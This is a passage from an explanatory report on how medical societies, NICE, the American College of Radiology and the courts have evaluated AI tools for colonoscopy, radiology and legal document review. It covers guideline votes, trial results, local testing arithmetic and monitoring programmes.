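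The American reversal is hard to explain by membership, since the association went from a recommendation in favor to no recommendation after hearing from the public, with the same trials and model. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the American guideline, and two of her co-authors on it, Dennis Shung and Farid Foroutan, also co-wrote the BMJ guideline, which reached a different verdict. They may have argued for the same position both times and been outvoted once, or the different procedures may have led them to different conclusions. There is no way to tell without a record of individual votes. In the European vote, almost a third of the clinicians voted with the minority, which shows that clinicians selected in the same way can disagree.

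Values clearly played some part, because the two European statements differ mainly in how they weigh a small chance of avoiding cancer against a larger chance of extra colonoscopies. But each statement also predicts what most well-informed patients would choose, and the predictions cannot both be right. The BMJ panel found no studies of patients' preferences about this software, so it inferred them from more general findings that patients value lower mortality and good care and worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and frequent surveillance. The European panel did the same. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by showing the estimates to many patients and asking whether they would want the software.

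The three patients on the BMJ panel were a small minority of its 21 members and could not represent everyone who has a colonoscopy. Their presence may still have made the other members take the burden of repeat examinations more seriously.

A wider comparison does not settle the matter either. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* (Nakajima, Saito and Nishikawa, 2026) examines who wrote the bowel screening guidelines in the G7 countries. Only Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had patients or members of the public on their panels. Germany and the United States both offer colonoscopy as a screening option, although only Germany's panel included patients. Nakajima and colleagues attribute the differences in advice mainly to national conditions, such as how many people attend screening and how many colonoscopies a health system can provide.

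Professional interest does not explain the split much better. Gastroenterologists lose no work to this software and gain surveillance colonoscopies from it, so Abbott's theory predicts that they would welcome it. The European society cautiously did, but the American association, which had the same kind of members, declined, although it could have cited the higher detection rate and its own draft in support. The American decision is better evidence of independence than the European one because it went against the members' apparent interest.

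At most, the evidence shows that the estimates were close enough that values, procedure and membership could each have tipped the result. Isolating the effect of membership would require giving the same evidence and voting rules to many panels with different mixes of people. A more modest study is under way. *Understanding Endoscopist Perspectives on CADe in Colonoscopy Guidelines* (Ahmad, Hassan and Mori, 2026) invited doctors in February 2026 to take a survey about how they interpret the three guidelines and which outcomes they consider most important. The survey will help explain the clinicians' side of the disagreement, but not what patients want.

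### Trials since the guidelines

Newer trials have mostly made the benefit look smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses an Italian trial of more than 1,000 people who had tested positive on a stool test. The software helped doctors find more adenomas, but it did not increase the number of advanced adenomas they found. An earlier, larger trial in similar patients also found no gain in advanced growths. Puig and Pellisé suggest that where doctors already find most of the dangerous growths, the software can add little except small ones (a ceiling effect).

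*Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports a trial of 1,399 people that supports this idea. Doctors found adenomas in 53.9% of patients without the software and 54.7% with it. The rate without the software was already far above the 36.7% average in the 44 earlier trials. The software did help doctors find sessile serrated lesions, in 9.0% of patients compared with 6.0% without it. These flat growths may account for a substantial share of the cancers that appear after a clear colonoscopy, so finding more of them could matter more than the unchanged adenoma rate. The most experienced doctors, who had done at least 10,000 colonoscopies, showed no improvement even in finding these lesions.

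Experience also mattered in Norway, where Pedersen, Mori and colleagues studied 13 doctors in everyday practice (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% when they used the software. Among the six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that clinics should give trainees priority.

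Earlier studies in ordinary practice had also found little benefit for experienced doctors. The first mammography software had a similar history, although its early tests were much weaker than the colonoscopy trials.

No trial is likely to measure the effect on deaths soon. The large trial of colonoscopy invitations described earlier, whose ten-year results were used in the model, has now followed its participants for 13 years. The invitation cut bowel cancer by 19% but did not significantly reduce deaths from it, according to the AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*. If more than 84,000 people were too few to show that colonoscopy saves lives, a modest improvement to it will be even harder to test. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 100,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting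 even the predicted drop in cancers.

### Whether doctors lose skill

In August 2025, five months after the guidelines appeared, a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues pointed to a harm that the model had not included. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall, plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

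The doctors may have come to rely on the software's boxes and searched less carefully without them. That would fit a smaller experiment, which had found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on. But the Polish researchers did not randomly assign anyone, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the change.

Workload is another possible cause. The number of unassisted examinations fell by only 147 after the software arrived, and the same doctors were now also performing examinations with AI. If they performed more than 147 of those, they were doing more colonoscopies than before, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. This would still be a problem for patients, but the remedy would be to lighten the doctors' schedules rather than to use less AI.

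The Norwegian study tested for lost skill by taking the software away. Afterwards, the six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 27.2% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.3% before they had used it. Three did worse and three did better. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work.

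The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian study was small enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study also used a different measure and could not separate the effect of AI from the extra practice, about two years of it, that some of the less experienced doctors gained.

If the Polish result is right, a clinic that uses AI for only some patients could find fewer adenomas than if it never used AI. Suppose the software raises the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and exposure to it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. The clinic would then have to use it in about 43% of colonoscopies to offset the loss. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different doctors and patients, but it suggests that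 leaving the software to each doctor's discretion, which all three guidelines allow, may be less safe than it sounds.

### A public body's answer

In 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to fund, gave conditional approval to six AI systems for colonoscopy. The approval lets hospitals use the systems while researchers gather more evidence.

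NICE judged the systems one by one, whereas the three panels had given a single verdict on the whole class. In an earlier draft, NICE found too little evidence for the health service to fund five systems for detecting polyps. It also called for more research on using ten systems in people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. Separate assessments make sense if the products perform differently, which researchers have begun to check. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies and pooled the detection results separately for each system.

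One response to the draft objected to the conditions, calling NICE's approach inconsistent and warning that it could delay benefits to patients. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* shows that the committee considered full approval for GI Genius, the Medtronic system with the most evidence behind it, but decided against it because the evidence was still mainly about the overall adenoma detection rate. NICE added that it has no fixed threshold of evidence for full approval, so a manufacturer cannot know in advance exactly how much evidence it will need.

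The evidence NICE wants includes the types and sizes of polyps found, changes in patients' treatment, and cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy. The American association asked for much the same and plans to revisit the question within one to two years of its 2025 guideline. Unlike NICE, which can make the health service's continued use of a system depend on these studies, the association can only wait for someone to do them.

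## The American College of Radiology's 2026 practice parameter for AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR) leaves each hospital or clinic to evaluate and choose its own AI products, whereas NICE and the colonoscopy panels evaluate products themselves. The practice parameter the ACR approved in 2026 sets out how a site should select, test and monitor the products it buys. Six years earlier, the college's main concern was stopping the FDA from letting AI read scans alone.

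### From the 2020 letter to the parameter

In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop on AI in medical imaging, where several developers suggested how the agency might authorise autonomous software, which could pick out normal scans or rule out urgent disease without a radiologist. The chairs of the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, objected in a joint letter. According to *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020), they doubted that the FDA could assure the safety of autonomous AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance, and wrote that a safe level of performance "is a long way off".

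Scanners and imaging protocols differ from site to site, and the chairs cited research in which algorithms often performed poorly across varied groups of patients. They also saw no established way to ensure that an algorithm kept working over time. They wanted developers to test on data from many sites and the FDA to wait until radiologists had used supervised software more widely. The agency had authorised autonomous retinal screening two years earlier.

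The chairs did welcome one kind of autonomous AI. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they proposed starting with software that looks for emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in people scanned for some other reason. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the finding gets overlooked in the report. If the software misses one, a radiologist still reads the scan, whereas a radiologist may never read a scan that software wrongly clears as normal. The distinction therefore makes sense on safety grounds, but it also separates software that adds to radiologists' work from software that replaces it.

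The college's next intervention is harder to attribute to self-interest, because radiologists stood to use the products involved rather than lose work to them. In March 2021 it joined the Radiological Society and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) in opposing a plan to exempt several kinds of imaging AI from FDA review before sale. ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) lists software that helps with triage, detection or diagnosis among the products affected.

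By January 2024 the college had signed a joint statement on AI with radiology societies from Europe, Canada, Australasia and the United States. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*, the statement included methods for judging whether a tool was suitable for "possible autonomous function".

The parameter grew out of a plan to accredit sites that use AI, set out in *The Road Map for ACR Practice Accreditation for Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Larson, Bhargavan-Chatfield and colleagues, 2025). The college needs a practice parameter for a service before it can accredit that service, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. A committee chaired by Tessa Cook of the University of Pennsylvania wrote the text with SIIM, and members could comment on a draft until late September 2025.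 The college's council approved the final version in May 2026. SIIM (2026) called it the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI responsibly in clinical work.

The college wrote the text by consensus and, unlike a GRADE panel, did not rate the certainty of the evidence or the strength of its recommendations. Its main reason for acting was practical. Christoph Wald, one of its leaders, said in Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that AI may not work in a practice as it did in testing before sale. By then the FDA had cleared more than 1,400 algorithms, about 80% of them for medical imaging, and few radiologists could have examined the evidence for more than a handful.

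### What the college asks of a site

The parameter covers software that marks, sorts, diagnoses or measures things on images, along with AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device, such as language models that help write reports. It excludes AI built into a scanner and AI used only for billing or scheduling. Almost every item is worded with "should". The few that use "must" include the requirements that doctors have the college's usual qualifications for the type of scan and that technical staff keep the system secure.

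| Step | What a site should do | What the college recommends, encourages or says a site may do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up an oversight group that includes a qualified image reader, meets regularly and keeps notes | Change the group's membership to avoid conflicts of interest |
| Inventory | List every model in use, with its version, start date, purpose and test results | — |
| Selection | Have a defined process and criteria | — |
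| Local acceptance testing | Test on local data against measures agreed beforehand | Have data scientists help decide how many cases to use |
| Training | Give users the manufacturer's instructions | Document the training (recommended) and add to it later (encouraged) |
| Monitoring | Track performance and review any harm that AI may have caused | Track how often users override the software |
| Models outside FDA regulation | All of the above | Add oversight (recommended), which may include review by an ethics board or lawyers |

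The governance group oversees each model from selection to retirement. A request for a new model should come from a clinical champion, a practitioner who wants to use it, and the champion should not sit on the group. This keeps the model's advocate from helping to approve it. The college also expects members to be impartial about the model under review, so a radiologist who helped develop it would normally step aside. This is easy to arrange in a large hospital, but a practice with four radiologists may struggle to find anyone who is both qualified and uninvolved.

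Version numbers matter because a manufacturer can change a model without changing its name. The college says manufacturers should warn customers before installing a new version, but it cannot require them to. It is less clear about what a site should do after an update. In a letter to the FDA on measuring how AI performs in use, ACR (2025) said that updates "require re-assessment", but the parameter's item on acceptance testing covers only a model's initial performance. A site could therefore record an update and rely on routine monitoring, rather than a new test, to reveal any harm.

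The college uses its mildest language in the parameter for the extra precautions on models outside FDA regulation. Unlike an FDA-cleared triage tool, a language model that drafts reports may have had no outside review. The college warns that general-purpose models can change unpredictably and have had little clinical validation. It also notes that when it wrote the parameter, no models that interpret a whole image were on the market for patient care in the United States. Specific rules would have been hard to write for products that barely existed, but hospitals will have to decide how to test these models before the college's scheduled five-year review.

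The college sets no minimum sensitivity, maximum rate of false alarms or number of cases to test. A single figure would not suit every use, because a hospital can tolerate more false alarms from software that moves urgent scans up the queue than from software whose results lead to biopsies. But because each site sets its own targets, one hospital can accept a product that another would reject on the same results, and both can say they followed the parameter.

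### How many cases a local test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to test software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It expects a sensitivity of about 90% and wants to estimate the true figure to within five percentage points. Sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the condition, so the hospital must work out how many scans with bleeding to include. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

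Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. With p at 0.90 and d at 0.05, the hospital needs about 139 scans that show bleeding. That number falls to 35 with a margin of ten percentage points and rises to 385 with a margin of three.

If one head scan in ten shows bleeding, the hospital has to collect about 1,390 consecutive scans to get 139 positive ones, which takes ten weeks at 20 scans a day. For a condition found in one scan in 50, it would need 6,950 scans, or almost a year's worth. The parameter also asks sites to tailor their measures to relevant groups of patients. A hospital that wanted the same precision for two age groups would need 139 positive scans from each.

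A smaller site might test the software on only 20 positive scans. If the software flagged 18 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Such a test might expose a product that fails badly on the site's scanners, but it couldn't distinguish a good product from a mediocre one.

Even 139 positive scans may be too few if the hospital will accept the software only when the whole plausible range for its sensitivity lies above 85%. That range extends five points below the measured sensitivity, so a product with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about half the time. The hospital would need roughly 360 positive scans to give that product an 80% chance of passing.

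Hospitals can save time by testing the software on known cases from their archives. But searching old reports finds only the bleeds that a radiologist noticed, and the software may do better on these scans than on the subtle ones that people miss. An archive sample with a high share of positives also gives a misleading idea of how many false alarms staff will face each day.

In its letter to the FDA, the ACR described a three-stage process that some institutions use to work around these problems. The institutions first run the model on cases with known answers, away from patient care, then try it with a limited group of everyday patients, and release it to everyone only if both stages go well. The process takes about three to six months, which is consistent with the arithmetic for a fairly common condition at a busy hospital.

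A hospital that gets disappointing results from a product may not have to reject it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a framework published in July 2026, recommends adjusting the score at which software raises an alarm, if needed, to suit local patients. It also calls for local recalibration where the law and the product allow it. The hospital would then need to test the new setting on new cases, since it used the old ones to choose that setting.

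### The qualified end-user

The parameter defines a qualified end-user as a licensed practitioner who can "independently interpret medical images without the aid of the imaging AI model", has training in the particular model, and can judge whether its output is valid. The college recommends that nobody else use imaging AI. It also advises against passing on or permanently storing the output unless a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the usual report.

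This is a sensible safety rule. Someone who can't read a head scan can't notice when the software mistakes a harmless calcium deposit for blood. Doctors also tend to defer to software, and a person who can't form an independent opinion has little choice but to do so. The college makes practices and their doctors responsible, and liable, for the care they give with AI. The maker of the autonomous retinal system accepted liability for its errors, but radiologists who expect to be blamed themselves have good reason to insist on being able to check the result.

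The same definition protects radiologists' work, because it mainly excludes nurses, physician assistants and general doctors who might use AI to read scans that they now send to a specialist. The college fights such changes in other ways too. ACR's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) counts 21 states in which the college stopped bills to widen what other practitioners may do, and an affiliated association gave $95,000 that year to campaigns against what the college calls "scope creep". Abbott's theory predicts that a profession will act this way when it cannot keep a machine out of its field.

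The claim extends beyond radiology because the definition refers to licensed practitioners, so a cardiologist who reads heart scans could meet it. It still rules out the way clinics use autonomous retinal screening, since their staff cannot interpret the photographs.

Two features of the rule suggest that safety does not fully explain it. The first is that the rule applies however well a product has performed. A rural hospital with no radiologist at night might do better if a doctor untrained in radiology used well-tested software than if that doctor worked alone. A trial could test this, but its results would not change how the definition applies.

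Being able to read a scan doesn't always help a user check the software. The ACR told the FDA that radiologists cannot easily confirm some of the measurements AI produces, and that risk scores may be verifiable only by following patients over time. A radiologist could spot an absurd result but not a moderately wrong one. The parameter still leaves the qualified end-user to check these outputs, although records of what later happened to patients would be a better check.

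The rule can still be defended for the software now on sale, because much of that software looks for one condition at a time and a radiologist has to read the rest of the scan anyway. It will be harder to defend if software can read whole scans reliably, because the college has not said what evidence would persuade it to relax the definition.

### The legal disclaimer

In the preamble to its practice parameters, the ACR describes the document as "an educational tool" and says it does not set a legal standard of care. The ACR cautions against using the text in lawsuits and says that a conscientious practitioner may depart from it. It adds that a practitioner who departs substantially may consider recording why.

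Courts can consider a guideline even if its publisher asks them not to. The preamble cites a 2003 Arizona case in which a concurring opinion called specialty societies' published standards "useful in determining the duty owed". A patient whose hospital never tested its software could show a court the parameter as evidence of what careful hospitals do. ACR (2025) promoted the draft as "a nationally recognized standard", which would also help that patient.

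The disclaimer also has a disadvantage for doctors. In a 2013 dispute between two medical societies and Iowa's nursing board, the state's supreme court declined to treat a college standard on fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray, as a national rule on who may perform it. The court relied on the college's own statement of the document's purpose. The same wording that helps shield radiologists from malpractice claims could therefore stop them from using the definition of a qualified end-user to exclude others from that role.

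### Assess-AI and ARCH-AI

The college offers two programmes to help sites follow its advice. Assess-AI, which began in late 2024, is a registry that monitors AI software in everyday use. A participating site sends details of each examination, the patient's demographics, the AI's result and the text of the radiologist's report. The site first removes all identifying information except the scan date, and it does not send the images.

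The registry checks the imaging AI's results against radiologists' reports. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a commercial language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The college calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The registry compares this answer with the imaging AI's result and shows the site how often the two agree, how that rate has changed, and how it compares with the rate at similar facilities. Staff can look up individual disagreements and examine the scans. ACR (2026) reports that by May 2026 the registry covered 12 uses, including blood clots in the lung, broken necks and breast density.

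Comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports can reveal a sudden problem, such as a drop in agreement after a scanner upgrade. It is a weaker test of accuracy because the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing the report. If both miss a bleed, the registry records agreement and staff have no reason to review the case. Agreement will also rise if radiologists start deferring to the software, even if accuracy doesn't improve.

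*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a British study that monitored two chest X-ray systems at two NHS trusts for three months, found a pattern that could mislead a registry in this way. Agreement between people and software held steady at one trust and rose at the other. The software's own output stayed stable for most findings, so the rise may have come from the people reading the X-rays. Rereading a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's result would help, but it would take up radiologists' time, which automated monitoring is meant to save.

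ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI) is a designation for sites, launched in mid-2024, before the parameter existed. A site must register for Assess-AI and attest that it has, among other things, a governance group, an inventory, and a way to test and monitor models. It then gets a badge to display to patients and insurers. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), written by leaders and staff of the programmes, describes the criteria as "intentionally not prescriptive". Unlike the seal in the Sunbeam deal, the badge endorses a site's way of working and promotes no manufacturer's product, but the college relies on the site's own attestation when awarding it.

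ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* says the governance group should include a clinical champion, but the later practice parameter says the champion should not be in the group. The parameter's rule is the better safeguard, and sites that followed the earlier rule may need to reorganise.

Participation was still small at the end of 2025, when the ACR counted 29 organisations in ARCH-AI and 24 facilities in Assess-AI. More than 2,500 facilities had installed the software that connects to its registries. The ARCH-AI figure understates the programme's reach because some members are large hospital groups. The college's chief executive said in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that the first 22 health systems had 965 facilities between them. Only four systems were then fully active in Assess-AI. Many recognised sites had apparently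 signed up for monitoring without yet sending data, though the college may also count facilities differently in the two programmes.

The listed fee for Assess-AI is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It runs from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for those with more than 55 radiologists and more than 55 locations, plus $500 for sites new to the college's registries. Miliard's *ACR unveils new AI quality assurance program for radiology practices* quotes Wald calling ARCH-AI "a low-cost, efficient system". The staff time needed to connect hospital systems, check that data are properly anonymised and investigate disagreements probably costs more than the fee.

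The college does not appear to have named any model that a site withdrew because of either programme. Coombs and colleagues say that registry data can lead to a pause or a return to an earlier version, but their examples are hypothetical and mostly end in milder steps, such as talking to the manufacturer or retraining users. Hospitals may have switched products off without announcing it. Without a public record, other buyers cannot learn from those decisions, and nobody can tell whether monitoring has led sites to stop using software that performs badly.

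The parameter puts little pressure on a site to stop using a model that performs poorly. When the college announced that it had approved the parameter, it said that the parameter and ARCH-AI both guide sites to "define stop rules", but that phrase does not appear in the parameter. The parameter calls for the governance group to oversee the retirement of models "as necessary" and to check that they perform as expected. A site can do both without deciding in advance how bad the results must be before it turns a model off.

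The college has an interest in this system too. Its parameter mentions Assess-AI as an example of a registry, and the college collects that registry's fees. It has also asked the FDA to let participation count towards the monitoring the agency requires of manufacturers after a product goes on sale. If the FDA agreed, manufacturers would have a reason to steer customers to the registry. The change could also produce much better data on how AI performs, provided the FDA did not mistake agreement with radiologists for accuracy.

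### Towards accreditation

On 1 December 2026 the college announced an accreditation programme for sites that use imaging AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and will assess governance, security, local acceptance testing, training and monitoring. The programme will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Under the plan by Larson and colleagues, accreditation would eventually replace ARCH-AI, and peer reviewers would examine a site's work.

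Reviewers could ask a hospital for the targets it set before a test and the number of cases it used, which would make it harder to pass off a token test as a real one. They will need to decide how many cases are enough, because the parameter sets no minimum. Federal law requires accreditation for mammography, but no comparable law covers imaging AI, so a hospital that fails could keep using its software unless an insurer or its own managers objected.

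## Lawyers and machine review of documents

Litigation lawyers were checking software on their own cases well before the American College of Radiology asked hospitals to do so. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a stage called discovery. The side that receives a request must search its files and hand over what the request covers, except privileged material such as legal advice. Under the federal rules, a lawyer must certify that the response followed a reasonable inquiry, and an incomplete response counts as a failure to respond. The rules also limit the work to what the case justifies. A company may have millions of emails, so the duty to respond completely can conflict with this limit.

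Traditionally, teams of lawyers read the documents one by one. Technology-assisted review (TAR) reduces the reading. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns to tell them apart and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. In continuous active learning, lawyers label the top-ranked documents, the software learns from those labels and ranks the rest again, and the cycle repeats until the lawyers have found nearly all the relevant documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that needs only a short query or a single relevant document to start.

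Researchers judge a review by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, which doctors would call sensitivity. Precision is the share of the documents it picks out that are relevant, the equivalent of positive predictive value. Poor recall hurts the side that asked for the documents, because evidence stays hidden. The side that answers bears most of the harm from poor precision, since it pays for extra reading and may hand over documents it could have kept. A party could get perfect recall by handing over everything, so researchers report both numbers or combine them in the F1 score, which is 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision).

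### How much people miss

Lawyers had reason to doubt their own searches as early as 1985. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied a database of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, assembled to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum they considered essential.

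For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron estimated what the searches had missed by taking random samples from the parts of the database most likely to hold more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing they were samples. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, and the true figure may have been lower because the unsampled parts could have held more. Precision averaged 79%, which helps explain the lawyers' confidence, because most of what they read was relevant and they could not see what was missing. The searches failed because paralegals had to guess the exact words used in the documents. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they did not do significantly better.

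That test covered keyword searching, but reading every page may also miss many relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, describe an experiment by Herbert Roitblat and two colleagues in which two professional teams separately reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a government inquiry into a merger. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28%.

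Grossman and Cormack then compared people and software directly, using results from the 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research exercise sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents covered by mock legal requests. For each request, law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could appeal against labels they thought were wrong, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. Grossman and Cormack used the final labels to score two of the teams and the original reviewers on five requests.

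| Subject of request | Recall with software | Recall by manual review | Precision with software | Precision by manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
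| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The advantage in precision was far too large to be due to chance. The average difference in recall was not statistically significant, and it came from two requests on which the manual reviewers did very badly. The manual reviewers' low precision was partly due to how rare relevant documents were. Only about 2,500 documents concerned prepaid deals, so when reviewers wrongly marked about 4% of the rest as relevant, their selection contained 19 irrelevant documents for every relevant one.

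Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% as plain mistakes, 31% as misreadings of the instructions and only 4% as debatable. One reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction missed an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". But Grossman and Cormack made these classifications themselves, and e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) notes that other researchers attributed more of the inconsistency to the vagueness of relevance as a concept.

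The choice of teams limits the result more. Grossman and Cormack said they picked the two teams they thought most likely to beat manual review. Cormack belonged to one of them, a University of Waterloo team that handled four of the five requests. The other was H5, a company that sells document searches. The comparison therefore shows that good software used by experts can beat ordinary reviewers, but not that a typical product will. The Waterloo team also read every document it handed over, using software to select what to read but leaving the final decisions to people.

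### Judges move first

The Sedona Conference is a nonprofit legal research group in which judges, lawyers and technical experts write guidance by consensus. It has no power over lawyers or courts. In its 2007 commentary on search methods, as quoted by Grossman and Cormack, the group called it a "myth" that manual review was as accurate as possible, but described the merits of automated methods as "very much open to debate".

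The commentary's editor, Jason Baron, had also helped start the TREC Legal Track. Baron (2007) traces the idea to a huge search of White House emails, which led Baron to look for research on the best search methods for legal work and find very little. Some of the people writing the guidance were also arranging the experiments it needed. None of the medical societies did this for mammography software before its use spread.

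Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued the first judicial opinion approving TAR in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. According to *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026), the ruling allowed lawyers to use the method in suitable cases with large volumes of documents if their process was reasonable, included quality control and was proportionate to the case. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, reports that the opinion cited their article when it described the goal as better recall and precision at a proportionate cost. Peck already knew the study, as he was one of three judges they had thanked for comments on a draft, though this doesn't change its results.

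Other judges followed, and in 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that it was "now black letter law" that courts would permit a party to use TAR. Judges agreed less about how much a party had to reveal about its TAR process. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) cites rulings from 2015 and 2017 that describe the courts as split.

Bar ethics committees played a smaller and later part than judges. The State Bar of California issued an opinion on electronic discovery in 2015, three years after *Da Silva Moore*, and it dealt with lawyers' competence to manage the process rather than the accuracy of any tool. The bar opinions on generative AI came later still. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, written in January 2021, says that no recognised body had set standards for TAR or approved particular tools. Judges probably moved first because they have to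 rule when two parties disagree about how to search the files, while a committee can put off a question for years.

### Checking a finished review

Courts could accept technology-assisted review (TAR) without requiring a certified product partly because lawyers can measure each review after it ends. Suppose a company reviews 500,000 documents and selects 20,000, of which 18,000 are relevant, so precision is 90%. To find recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review selected, the company has to estimate how many relevant documents are among the 480,000 it discarded.

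Its lawyers draw 1,500 of the discarded documents at random, read them and find 15 that are relevant. The share of relevant documents in the discard pile, called the elusion rate, is therefore about 1%, which suggests that the review missed 4,800 documents:

recall = 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 4,800) = 79%

Because the estimate rests on only fifteen relevant documents, the true elusion rate could plausibly be from 0.56% to 1.64%. That would mean between about 2,700 and 7,900 missed documents, and a recall between 70% and 87%. The lawyers would need to read about 6,000 discarded documents to halve that range.

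The calculation also depends on the lawyers labeling the sample correctly, which the TREC results give reason to doubt. If they overlooked five relevant documents in the sample, the best estimate of recall drops to 74%. A second reader for the sample would help catch such errors and would cost far less than a second review of the whole collection.

### Who gained and who lost

Clients gained most, because reading accounted for most of the cost of discovery. In Grossman and Cormack's comparison, people using software read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Language models may cut costs further. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both AI review and review by on-site lawyers put AI review in a lower price band per document, and none put it clearly higher. The sample is small, and Robinson discloses a senior post at a company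 that sells AI-assisted review. The price per document also leaves out some of the cost of human checks.

The work that disappeared belonged mostly to the lawyers who did the first reading, often on short contracts. In March 2011 a New York Times headline already read "Armies of Expensive Lawyers Replaced by Cheaper Software". Law firms that billed for the reading also lost revenue, but senior lawyers still decided what counted as relevant, judged the samples and certified the result, which are the tasks Abbott's theory predicts a profession will defend. The people losing work had little say in the guidance. The profession also faced a shortage much like the one in European mammography. The Sedona commentary had already conceded that the profession lacked the time and resources to read everything.

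Vendors were involved on both sides of the comparison. Companies made up most of the 2009 TREC teams, and document-review firms supplied the professional reviewers. H5 declined to say how many hours its people had spent, so its full saving in labour is unknown. Ten years after their study, Grossman and Cormack (2021) complained that some in the industry were using "pseudo-science" to promote products labelled as AI or TAR and to attack studies that contradicted their claims. They also criticised "educational" events sponsored by vendors. TREC had given buyers an independent comparison, but its results covered only the teams tested in a given year and did not show how well products sold later would perform.

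### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review documents without learning from labelled examples. Lawyers write a prompt that describes the case and what counts as relevant, and the model applies it to each document. Berman and colleagues explain that one such product, Relativity's aiR for Review, gives each document a score, a written explanation and the considerations that might reverse its prediction. Lawyers usually made the final decision on documents that older software ranked highly, but the newer tools can make that decision.

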